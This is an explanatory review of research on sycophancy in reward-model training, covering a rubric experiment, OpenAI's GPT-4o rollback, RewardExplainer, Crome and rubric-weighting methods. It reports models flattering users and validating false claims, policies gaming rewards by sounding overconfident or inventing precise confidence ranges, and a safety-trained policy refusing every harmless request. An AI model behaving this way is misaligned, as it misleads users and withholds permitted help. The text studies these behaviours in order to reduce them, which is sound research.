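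First, Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to produce sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. It gave 2,072 values a score of at least 3 out of 5, including "helpfulness" and "thoroughness". The researchers kept 200 that combined a high score with frequent use. For each of these, Claude then predicted which answer a judge devoted to that value would prefer in 20 scenarios, each with one sycophantic and one appropriate answer. For empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, it predicted the sycophantic answer in 18 of the 20 scenarios, and for safety in 11. These scores may be inflated, because the prompt described how the value was supposed to lead to sycophancy. From the 50 highest-ranking values, the researchers picked 20 that were not near-synonyms.

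Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics, following instructions that asked for criteria for each value. Neither the instructions nor the rubrics mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics describe it. The rubric for social harmony favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the one for supportiveness penalises answers that challenge the user's position. The rubric for empathy is milder and mainly rewards answers that validate the user's feelings and make them feel heard. Each value also got a suppressed rubric that rewards its opposite. For empathy, the suppressed rubric rewards factual accuracy and intellectual honesty, and gives no credit for emotional validation unless it serves the truth.

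The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics, and one more on a neutral rubric. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt, here eight, and learns from how they compare. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 using the rubric. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

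advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the judge gives a 4 to one answer that agrees with the user and a 3 to each of the other seven. The agreeable answer then has an advantage of about 2.65, and the others have −0.38 each. The advantages would be the same if the judge had given the agreeable answer a 5 and the others a 1. A slight preference for agreement can push the policy as hard as a strong one if the judge applies it consistently.

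To measure sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave each trained policy about 3,300 test messages, each containing a claim whose validity they had annotated in advance. A language model graded the replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flagged a reply as inappropriate agreement if it did not challenge a claim that needed correction. In two checks, this grader matched human judgments on 92% and 93% of examples. The grader had no access to the training rubrics, so it could not reward a policy just for following them.

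After 1,000 steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% for the emphasised rubrics, 37.89% for the neutral one and 36.93% for the suppressed ones. The gap between emphasised and suppressed rubrics grew throughout training, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points, followed by narrative integrity (accepting the user's account of events) at 4.66 and social harmony at 3.97.

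The effects are small compared with the uncertainty about any single policy. On the seven-step scale, 38 of the 40 policies had confidence intervals that overlapped the neutral policy's. The stronger evidence is that the emphasised rubric produced more sycophancy than the suppressed one for all 20 values. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in a million tries.

But the researchers had chosen these values because they expected this result, so the experiment could not show whether the content of the rubric matters or whether stressing any value makes a policy more agreeable. So they repeated it with 20 values drawn at random from the taxonomy. The gap was positive for some, such as self-expression and context-awareness, and negative for others, such as clinical precision and realistic expectations. The wording of the rubrics is a plausible reason for the difference.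 The context-awareness rubric rewards content that fits the user's "evident worldview", while the clinical precision rubric penalises reassuring generalities.

The control also limits what we can conclude about warmth from the main result. The rubrics that most directly rewarded validation or deference produced the largest gaps. A rubric could instead define support as, for example, helping the user succeed, which sometimes requires telling them they are wrong. In separate work that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Warmth may therefore carry some risk even without a badly worded rubric, but the rubric experiment doesn't isolate that risk.

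### The GPT-4o update

A similar side effect appeared in April 2025 with GPT-4o, in a product that had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. According to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an update meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective instead made its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI acknowledges in the post that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

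The second post, from May 2, explains that OpenAI trains with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. Together they weakened the main reward signal, and the company thinks the new reward from users' ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from training without the new reward, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

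Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they could reproduce the bias of the new reward and favour a model trained to earn users' approval.

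Two days after the release, it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. The next day it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, letting behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Most of these are changes to testing, and OpenAI did not say in its posts how it changed the weights of the reward signals afterwards.

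### Forbidding sycophancy or removing its source

A developer who discovers that a rubric produces sycophancy might simply add an item that forbids it. If the source is another item that rewards affirmation, the two will conflict whenever the user is wrong. Suppose that the affirmation item has weight a and is met only by answers that endorse the user's view, and that the new item has weight b and is met by answers that don't endorse a false claim. An answer that corrects the user earns b. An answer that agrees earns a, plus b whenever the judge fails to notice that the claim is false. If the judge notices a fraction q of the time, correction earns more on average only if

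q · b > a.

With Gunjal and colleagues' weights for pitfalls and optional items, b is 0.9 and a is 0.3, so correction scores higher only if the judge catches more than a third of the false claims. If affirmation counts as important, with a weight of 0.7, the judge has to catch 78%. The prohibition would then work on obvious mistakes and fail on subtle ones, where the user most needs the correction. Without the affirmation item, a is zero, and correction scores higher if the judge catches any false claims.

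The GPT-4o episode fits this account, since a restraint on sycophancy stopped working when the balance of rewards changed. The rubric experiment only partly supports it. The suppressed rubrics removed the reward for affirmation and in most cases explicitly rewarded correction or accuracy, yet they lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral rubric. Either most of the policy's sycophancy came from somewhere else, perhaps from earlier training that deleting a harmful rubric item does not undo, or 1,000 steps were too few to remove it.

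Some evidence suggests that a plain instruction can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues prompted the reward model for Claude 2 with a dialogue in which the user asks for truthful answers. With best-of-N sampling, this version selected more truthful answers than the ordinary one, although its weights, and any preference for agreement they encoded, were unchanged. Adding this prompt is close to adding a rubric item against sycophancy. But best-of-N only chooses among answers that the language model already writes. A policy trained against the same reward would have many more opportunities to find false endorsements that the reward model misses.

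None of these studies trained a policy on a rubric that both rewards affirmation and forbids sycophancy, so the size of the problem is unknown. If developers can edit the rubric, rewording the affirmation item looks more promising than leaving it alone or deleting it. The reworded item could reward acknowledging the user's feelings but give no credit for endorsing their claims. It would then no longer conflict with the item against sycophancy, because a kind answer that corrects the user's mistake could satisfy both.

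A conventional reward model has no rubric item to reword, so the developer has to change the training labels. Movva and colleagues tried this with a different unwanted preference, Chatbot Arena voters' tendency to choose harmful answers over refusals. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not fall noticeably. The same fix would be harder for sycophancy, because the developer would first have to determine which of the users' claims were false, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did for their audit.

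## Training on counterfactual pairs: RewardExplainer and Crome

Movva and colleagues corrected a reward model by reversing the labels of existing pairs. That works only if the dataset already contains enough pairs that show the flaw. A developer can also write counterfactual pairs, whose answers differ in a single attribute, and label them by rule. Training then proceeds much as before, often with the same loss, but the pairs encode different information. Several hundred pairs in which the more confident answer is always the worse one come close to specifying that a confident tone has no value in itself, which no ordinary label does.

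Adding a few pairs can remove a bias. In the earlier example, agreeable answers won 60 of 100 otherwise equal pairs. If a developer adds 20 pairs in which a rule marks the agreeable answer as the loser, agreeable answers win 60 of 120, and the fitted bonus for agreement is zero. With 40 added pairs, they win 60 of 140, and the bonus becomes ln(60/80), or −0.29, so the reward model penalises agreement.

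A developer can also label the added pairs as ties. A tie counts as half a win for each answer, so ties shrink the bonus less than losses do but can't overcorrect by pushing it below zero.

### How RewardExplainer finds a bias

Before writing counterfactual pairs, a developer has to know which attribute to vary. He et al. train a small language model, the explainer, to suggest attributes. Given a prompt and two answers scored by a reward model, it lists behaviours, called mechanisms, that might explain the difference in scores. They first trained the explainer to imitate explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs.

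He and his colleagues then used the reward model to sort good explanations from bad ones. For each of 4,000 pairs, the explainer proposed several mechanisms. A language model checked that the behaviour was clearly present in the higher-scoring answer and absent or much weaker in the other. As in the test described earlier, it then removed the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer and added it to the other. A mechanism passed if both edits moved the reward in the expected direction. The researchers used DPO to make the explainer more likely to produce mechanisms that pass.

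For RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed the test on new pairs, compared with 43% to 45% of the trained explainers' explanations. The test accepts any change in the right direction, however small, so some explanations may pass by luck.

To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs that RM-Mistral-7B had scored. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with the human label on that pair. GPT-5.5 condensed the remaining mechanisms into six. The researchers illustrate them with rewrites of one plain answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

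| Mechanism | What the rewrite does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same figure in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | Changes "expect" to "anticipate" and "around" to "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the earlier accuracy figure from the user's question |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other metrics that the user did not ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
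| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

Assertive decisiveness and quantified uncertainty are relevant to hallucination. A policy could earn reward from RM-Mistral-7B by sounding more certain than it should, or by making up a precise confidence range. Nothing in the user's question supports the range in the example.

None of the six mechanisms is agreement with a mistaken user, but the method could have missed it, because it keeps only mechanisms from pairs on which the reward model and the human disagreed. If labellers liked agreement and the reward model learned this preference from them, the two would usually make the same choice, and the filter would remove those pairs. When the researchers separately summarised RM-Mistral-7B's preferences without this filter, they found that it favours friendly, validating language, and they noted a possible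 link with sycophancy. The method is therefore better at finding where a reward model departs from its labellers than at finding the labellers' own mistakes.

### Fine-tuning on the six mechanisms

For each mechanism, He and colleagues sampled 500 pairs from a public preference dataset. They left the preferred answer unchanged and had GPT-4o write the mechanism into the rejected one. They used a second call to GPT-4o to check that the preferred answer was still better in substance and that only the rejected answer showed the mechanism. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of the 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length limit.

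The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned the reward model on all 1,550, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 1,550 ordinary pairs. For two more reward models, they found each one's mechanisms and then repeated the procedure. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial features mislead a reward model, and JudgeBench tests its general accuracy. All scores are percentages.

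| Reward model | Fine-tuning | RewardHackBench | Its sycophancy category | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | With targeted pairs | 77.8 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 77.6 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | With targeted pairs | 78.7 | 78.6 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
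| Skywork-V2-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | With targeted pairs | 78.0 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

All three reward models improved more on both bias benchmarks with the targeted pairs than with ordinary data, which served as the control, but ordinary data accounts for much of the improvement. RM-Mistral-7B gained 8.5 points on RewardHackBench with the targeted pairs and 6.0 with ordinary data alone. The targeted pairs helped more clearly on JudgeBiasBench, where the same model gained 5.5 points with them and 1.1 with ordinary data alone. For the Skywork model, which started out strongest, the targeted pairs added less than half a point on either benchmark.

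Training on ordinary pairs lowered all three reward models' scores on the sycophancy category by 2.4 to 5.2 points, as one would expect if the labels in those pairs favour agreement. With the targeted pairs, FsfairX-LLaMA3 and RM-Mistral-7B scored higher than their original versions, but the Skywork model scored lower. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that the method reduces a preference for sycophancy. The percentages are consistent with a category of 210 test items, in which case RM-Mistral-7B's improvement over its original version amounts to two items.

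### Crome: wins for what matters, ties for the rest

RewardExplainer's pairs target only the biases that the explainer has found. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method meant to avoid this limit. For each question, Crome first has Gemini 2.0 Flash list about five attributes that should matter in an answer, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The list is in effect a rubric, but Crome uses it to write training pairs rather than to score answers.

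Gemini either improves a losing answer from the original data on one attribute or makes a winning answer worse on one attribute. The instruction determines the label, because the version with more of the attribute should win. These pairs are meant to make the reward model sensitive to each attribute separately.

Attributes that should not affect the reward are harder to handle because nobody can list them all. Crome takes two answers to the same question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so any remaining difference between them, whether in length, tone or something no one has thought of, should earn no reward.

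Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and an answer confidently gives 1991 instead of 1989. A developer could write these pairs about the error:

| Pair | Question | Answer A | Answer B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome, accuracy | When did the Berlin Wall fall? | "It definitely fell in 1989." | "It definitely fell in 1991." | A wins |
| Crome, neutral | How do I descale a kettle? | "It definitely fell in 1991." | "I think it fell in 1991." | Tie |
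| RewardExplainer, decisiveness | When did the Berlin Wall fall? | "It fell in 1989." | "It definitely fell in 1991." | A wins |

The two answers in the accuracy pair have the same tone, so only the year can explain the label. In the neutral pair, only the tone differs, and the label favors neither answer. The RewardExplainer pair starts from the rejected answer "I think it fell in 1991" and rewrites it to sound more confident, but it is still rejected. The two answers in this pair now differ in both accuracy and tone, so the reward model can lower its loss by giving more weight to accuracy, less to confidence, or both.

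Labelling the two false answers a tie under the original question would be a mistake, because a hedged false claim is better than an unhedged one. The developer does not have to decide how much better the hedged answer is when using the question about the kettle.

For the accuracy pair, Crome uses the usual loss. For a tie, with d as the gap between the two rewards, the loss is

−½ [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)].

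This is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when either answer leads by 2 points. Crome gives the two losses equal weight. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign before the tie loss, which would push the rewards apart and is evidently a slip.)

Before training, Srivastava and colleagues run each pair that Gemini produces through an ordinary reward model and keep only the pairs for which the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label. They keep a tie only if the ordinary reward model clearly prefers one of the two useless answers, giving it more than a 70% chance of winning.

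Srivastava and colleagues explain that if a reward model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, ties under unrelated questions teach it to do so only when the content is relevant. But a reward model that learns this could still overvalue bullet points in relevant answers.

Agreement with the user is an even harder case because it depends on what the user said. An answer about the Berlin Wall neither agrees nor disagrees with a user who asked the question about the kettle, so a tie there cannot teach the reward model to be neutral about agreement. A developer would need prompts that differ only in the user's stated view, which can also be used to measure a policy's sycophancy.

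### What else a rewrite changes

In the 2025 version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of Crome, the error in the learned weights depends mainly on the number of attributes that matter and grows only logarithmically with the number that do not. The proof assumes that changing an attribute that matters leaves all the irrelevant ones unchanged. Real rewrites often break this assumption. The researchers cite an earlier finding, from work on a method called RATE, that language models often make unintended changes when they edit a text, such as making it more formal or removing HTML tags.

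The problem appears in one of He and colleagues' examples, where the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the mechanism was answering directly before giving context. The original answer was muddled and suggested at one point that cattle have wings. To make it more direct, the rewriting model inserted "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also added a clear statement of the truth, so directness may not explain the increase. Two language models rated the method's rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should, though one of them, GPT-5-mini, had written the rewrites.

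Unintended changes are a particular risk for RewardExplainer's training pairs, because GPT-4o edited every rejected answer and none of the preferred ones. A reward model could learn to penalise traces of GPT-4o's editing instead of the mechanism. The control does not rule this out, because it contained no pairs edited this way. A better control would have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answers without adding any mechanism.

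This problem affects Crome less because the rewritten answer is labeled as preferred when Gemini has improved it and as rejected when Gemini has made it worse, so signs of rewriting do not predict the label. Crome also reuses these pairs with unrelated questions and labels them as ties. If Gemini tends to make answers longer when it makes them clearer, training on the ties discourages the reward model from scoring answers higher for the extra length.

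The model that writes the pairs may also share the reward model's bias. If GPT-4o favors confident prose, it will sometimes judge the rejected answer to be the better one after the rewrite. The check then discards the pair, although it may be the kind that would most improve the reward model. With Crome, a shared error can end up in the labels. If Gemini wrongly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991, it might insert that year when asked to improve the accuracy of a correct answer, and the reward model would learn to prefer the mistake.

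In the conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained with Crome only reproduces Gemini's preferences. On RewardBench, Gemini alone chose the better answer 85.0% of the time, and the Crome-trained model did so 87.9% of the time. Crome must therefore add something, though the trained model could still share Gemini's systematic errors. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote the counterfactual pairs instead of Gemini, Crome's lead over the best competing method fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

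### Crome's results on benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues added Crome's pairs to UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, making it about 3.5 times as large. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs with answers borrowed from other questions. They tested each method on a conventional reward model, which scores each answer, and on a pairwise model, which takes both answers together as input and picks one. Both models were based on Gemma-2-9B-IT. ReWordBench contains RewardBench items changed in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or adding punctuation.

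| Test | Type of model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Conventional | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| | Pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| reWordBench | Conventional | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| | Pairwise | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | Conventional | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| | Pairwise | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

Crome made both types of model slightly worse at predicting UltraFeedback's own labels and better at the other tests. This is a sensible trade if those labels contain some bias. With the conventional reward model, however, Crome beat RRM by only 2.0 points on RewardBench and scored 3.3 points lower on that benchmark's harder chat questions. More data does not explain Crome's advantage with the pairwise model, because giving RRM 50% more pairs barely changed its RewardBench score.

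Srivastava and colleagues also tested the pairwise models on items where the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Accuracy was 63.5% with ordinary training, 67.7% with RRM and 83.2% with Crome. Crome's result is impressive, but it doesn't cleanly show whether the method works against a bias that nobody listed. In an example from the paper, Gemini lists conciseness among the attributes that matter, so some of Crome's pairs may have trained the model on length directly.

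Crome raised accuracy from 58.7% to 65.3% on the factuality questions of RewardBench 2, which are the most relevant to hallucination. Scores for mathematics and for following precise instructions each fell by about 2 points.

The evidence for the ties is mixed. Without them, the pairwise model beat RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench, and adding ties under unrelated questions increased this lead to 5.4. On reWordBench, the same ties reduced the lead from 9.2 points to 8.1, although they are meant to make the model robust to irrelevant changes. A different kind of tie did best there, with a lead of 12.5 points. For these ties, Gemini rewrote the losing answer to match the winning one in substance but kept its original style.

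### From the reward model to the policy

He and colleagues did not train a policy on their repaired reward models or use them for best-of-N. Their results therefore show that the reward models became harder to mislead on benchmarks, but not that a policy trained on them would behave better.

In 2025, Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome only with best-of-N. Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote several answers to each of 2,985 prompts, different pairwise models each picked the best, and GPT-4 compared their picks. With 4 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick on 28% of the prompts and the ordinary model's on 14%, and called the rest ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. The gap widened because GPT-4 called fewer ties, while Crome's share of the decided comparisons stayed at about 67%.

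The results on WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, are less encouraging. As N rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer increased from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Stronger selection made answers less safe with both models, though the increase in harmful answers was smaller with Crome.

The 2026 version also uses the reward models to train policies. Srivastava and colleagues had each pairwise model label Gemma-2-9B-IT's own answers, then trained a separate copy of Gemma on each model's labels with DPO. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline. After correction for length, the policy trained with Crome won 59.9% of comparisons, against 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with the ordinary model. Without the correction, RRM's policy was slightly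 ahead, at 79.6% to 78.5%, but its answers were longer. The corrected results suggest that at least part of the reward model's improvement carried over to the policy. Srivastava and colleagues did not report whether the policy trained with Crome flattered users less or made fewer false claims.

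## Changing the weights of a rubric-based reward

Training on counterfactual pairs changes a reward model's preferences indirectly, so a developer has to test the retrained model to find out how much its preferences changed. If the reward is a weighted sum of rubric items, the developer can change each preference directly by adjusting its weight.

A hypothetical reward has items for helpfulness, accuracy and sycophancy. Fitting the weights to preference labels gave 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 respectively, so the reward includes a small bonus for sycophancy.

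| | Helpful | Accurate | Sycophantic | Reward at the fitted weights | Reward with the sycophancy weight at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Answer B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Answer A scores 0.1 higher than B at the fitted weights, even though B is more accurate. Without the sycophancy bonus, A drops to 4.6 and B scores higher. B also scores higher at any sycophancy weight below about 0.27.

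Setting the sycophancy weight to zero may not be enough if the judge also gives agreeable answers higher marks on other items. If the judge rated A's helpfulness at 4, A would score 5.6 even without a sycophancy bonus and beat B again. The developer would then need a weight below about −0.07 to make B win.

### Earlier rewards with separate weights

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward of this kind from 13 features, such as factuality, readability and repetitiveness. A prompted language model scores each answer on every feature, and logistic regression finds the weights that best predict human choices. Sharma and colleagues' regression on HH-RLHF works similarly, but Go and colleagues used theirs to select answers.

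Go and colleagues tested their feature-based reward model with best-of-N sampling, using 16 answers per prompt from a small language model. On HH-RLHF, with GPT-3.5 scoring the features, Claude 2 preferred the chosen answer to a random one from the same 16 in 81% of cases, compared with 59% for a conventional reward model. Part of the lead comes from GPT-3.5 being stronger than the model underlying the conventional reward model. But when both used Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 74% and 59%, so splitting the judgment into features also seems to help. Go and colleagues did not edit the weights by hand or train a policy.

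In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) added a weighted sum to a conventional reward to correct how a policy handles unsafe requests. They had first tried human labels, but the resulting policy refused every harmless request in their evaluation set. The comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals, and fixing this required repairing the dataset.

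For the rule-based version, a grader model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or judgmental language. Written rules determine which combinations are best for a given type of request. The researchers then fit the weights by minimising

max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer)),

where R is the conventional reward plus the weighted sum. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. The rankings come from the rules, so a change in policy requires new rules and a quick refit instead of new labels.

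Mu and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and had members of their team check the answers. The policy trained with the repaired human labels avoided unsafe content in every case but answered only 84.7% of the requests it should have answered. The policy trained with the rule-based reward avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. These results are good evidence that a reward with explicit weights can steer a policy under reinforcement learning, though only on one fairly narrow kind of behaviour. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to broader principles such as honesty and harmlessness, evaluating each separately.

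### From a constitution to 329 items

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to build a rubric covering nearly everything that matters in an assistant's behaviour. They started from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document describing how the company wants the model to behave. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the document into sections and turned each one into rubric items. Each item contains a quotation from the constitution, a definition of the behaviour, a scale with a description of each level, and notes for the grader.

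For example, one item concerns clever arguments for breaking an absolute prohibition. An answer scores 0 if it upholds the prohibition, even if it admits that it can't rebut the argument. It scores 1 if it wavers, perhaps by suggesting an exception "just this once", and 2 if it treats the argument as decisive.

The researchers revised the items over several passes to meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example |
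|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The rubric includes the full range of behaviours that matter for the reward | Accuracy and clarity have items, although no experiment changes their weights |
| Coherence | Each item measures a single behaviour | Two items, for left-leaning and right-leaning argument, replaced one for political balance |
| Monotonicity | A higher score always means more of the behaviour | Feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft have separate items |
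| Judgeability | A grader can score the item from the information it has | The researchers dropped deliberate underperformance, since one answer doesn't show what the model could have done |

Monotonicity matters because a weight can only favour higher scores or lower ones. If a single scale ran from too harsh to too soft, the best feedback would be in the middle, and no weight could favour it. Coverage matters because training can change any behaviour that the reward leaves out, and the developer would have no weight to adjust to correct it.

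The final rubric has 329 items, of which about 60% concern avoiding harm and being helpful. Scoring every answer on all of them would take a lot of computation, and many rarely apply. Gaebler and colleagues therefore kept only the items whose scores varied enough in at least one of their four tests, plus every item whose weight they planned to change. The threshold for variation was about 0.47 bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no item that gets a "yes" 10% of the time. The resulting active set has 89 items, so the rewards in the experiments don't include the other 240.

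### Scoring sycophancy by comparison

Sycophancy is hard to judge from an answer alone. If a user says they love a poem and the model praises it, the model may be flattering them or the poem may be good. The first version of the sycophancy item was based on signs such as praising language, so it would have penalised deserved praise too.

Gaebler and colleagues instead measured sycophancy with a counterfactual comparison. The grader rewrites the user's message, removing any sign of what the user wants to hear but keeping the poem and the request. The model under evaluation answers this neutral version from scratch, and the grader compares the two answers. If the original answer shifted towards what the user wanted to hear, it gets a sycophancy score of up to 4, depending on how far the substance moved. If it shifted the other way, it is scored on a separate item called performative independence.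 Differences in tone, warmth or length do not count.

Suppose the model gives the poem 4 out of 5 when the user says they love it and 3 out of 5 when the user expresses no opinion. The higher rating counts as sycophancy. If both ratings are 4, the answer scores zero for sycophancy, even if it praises the poem warmly. The comparison measures whether the user's opinion changes the model's judgment, not whether the judgment is right, so a model that overrates every poem by the same amount would also score zero.

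*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, shows what can go wrong without such a comparison. The paper distinguishes deference, which is changing one's judgment to suit the user, from receptiveness, which is engaging seriously with the user's view while remaining free to disagree. For example, the reply "I can see why you like the poem, but I think it has important flaws" is receptive but not deferential.

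One experiment used replies from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the top reply said the poster was in the wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from OpenAI, rewrote these replies to be more receptive and kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases. The rewrites scored much higher than the originals on four existing indicators of sycophancy, including validation and positivity, so a developer who penalised those indicators would be penalising courtesy.

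The courtesy also appears worth keeping. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. The difference was 1.66 points among participants who agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, so sympathy for that person does not explain the preference. For replies written by language models, which were already more receptive, the gain was only 0.13 points. The rewrites may have been more fluent, and participants stated preferences rather than acting on the advice.

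Asking a model to be more receptive can also make it more deferential. Isley and colleagues measured deference by presenting each conflict once from the user's perspective and once in a neutral third-person account. Their score is the share of cases in which the model blames the user less in the user's version. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no average effect.

| Model | No instruction | Told to be receptive | Answers first, then rewrites receptively |
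|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

When the models reached a judgment before changing the style, they became considerably more receptive, and their deference hardly changed. These results come from prompting, but they suggest that a reward for warmth should be paired with a separate check on the model's judgment, such as the counterfactual item.

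### Fitting the weights to AI rankings

Gaebler and colleagues built a separate reward for each of three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, using the model itself as both grader and judge.

The researchers first generate a pool of candidate answers for each prompt. Repeated sampling produces answers that are too similar, so they ask the model for specific kinds of answers. For feedback on a poem, for example, the model writes five answers, one for each rating from 1 to 5. It then scores each candidate on the 89 items. Finally, it reads the full constitution and ranks the candidates by repeatedly picking the one that best follows it from those left.

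The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β_1 φ_1(x, y) + … + β_89 φ_89(x, y),

where φ_i is the score on item i and β_i is its weight. To fit the weights, the researchers use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. At each pick, the probability of choosing a candidate is e^r for that candidate divided by the sum of e^r over all the candidates still available. If three candidates have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being picked first. The second then has a 73% chance of beating the third, so this ranking has a probability of about 49%. The fitted weights are those that make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

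The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. All three models had ranked the answers under the same constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Telling a model to follow a principle therefore did not ensure that its rankings reflected it.

The reward as a whole may not discourage sycophancy even if sycophancy has a negative weight. If GPT-OSS tends to score agreeable answers higher on helpfulness, the helpfulness weights will reward some sycophancy, as in the invented example where A's helpfulness rose to 4.

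To check the fitted rewards, Gaebler and colleagues compared the rewards' rankings with those of five existing reward models. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the existing models about as closely as the existing models agreed with one another. Agreement was weaker for GPT-OSS, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and weaker for all three models in the other tests. It isn't clear how much the weaker agreement matters, since the existing reward models may favour sycophancy.

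### Penalising sycophancy

To reduce sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the fitted reward:

new reward = fitted reward − β · σ · (sycophancy score + performative independence score).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the fitted reward over the candidates. With β at 1, each additional point of sycophancy costs an answer one standard deviation of reward. The researchers tried β at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and also an infinite penalty, which selects the candidate with the lowest combined score and uses the rest of the reward only to break ties. (Shapira and colleagues instead derive the smallest sufficient penalty mathematically.)

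The formula also penalises performative independence, because otherwise the policy could learn to contradict users. If the model would give a poem 3 out of 5 without knowing the user's opinion, then for a user who loves the poem, a rating of 4 counts as sycophancy and a 2 as performative independence. Strong penalties on both favour the candidate that gives a 3.

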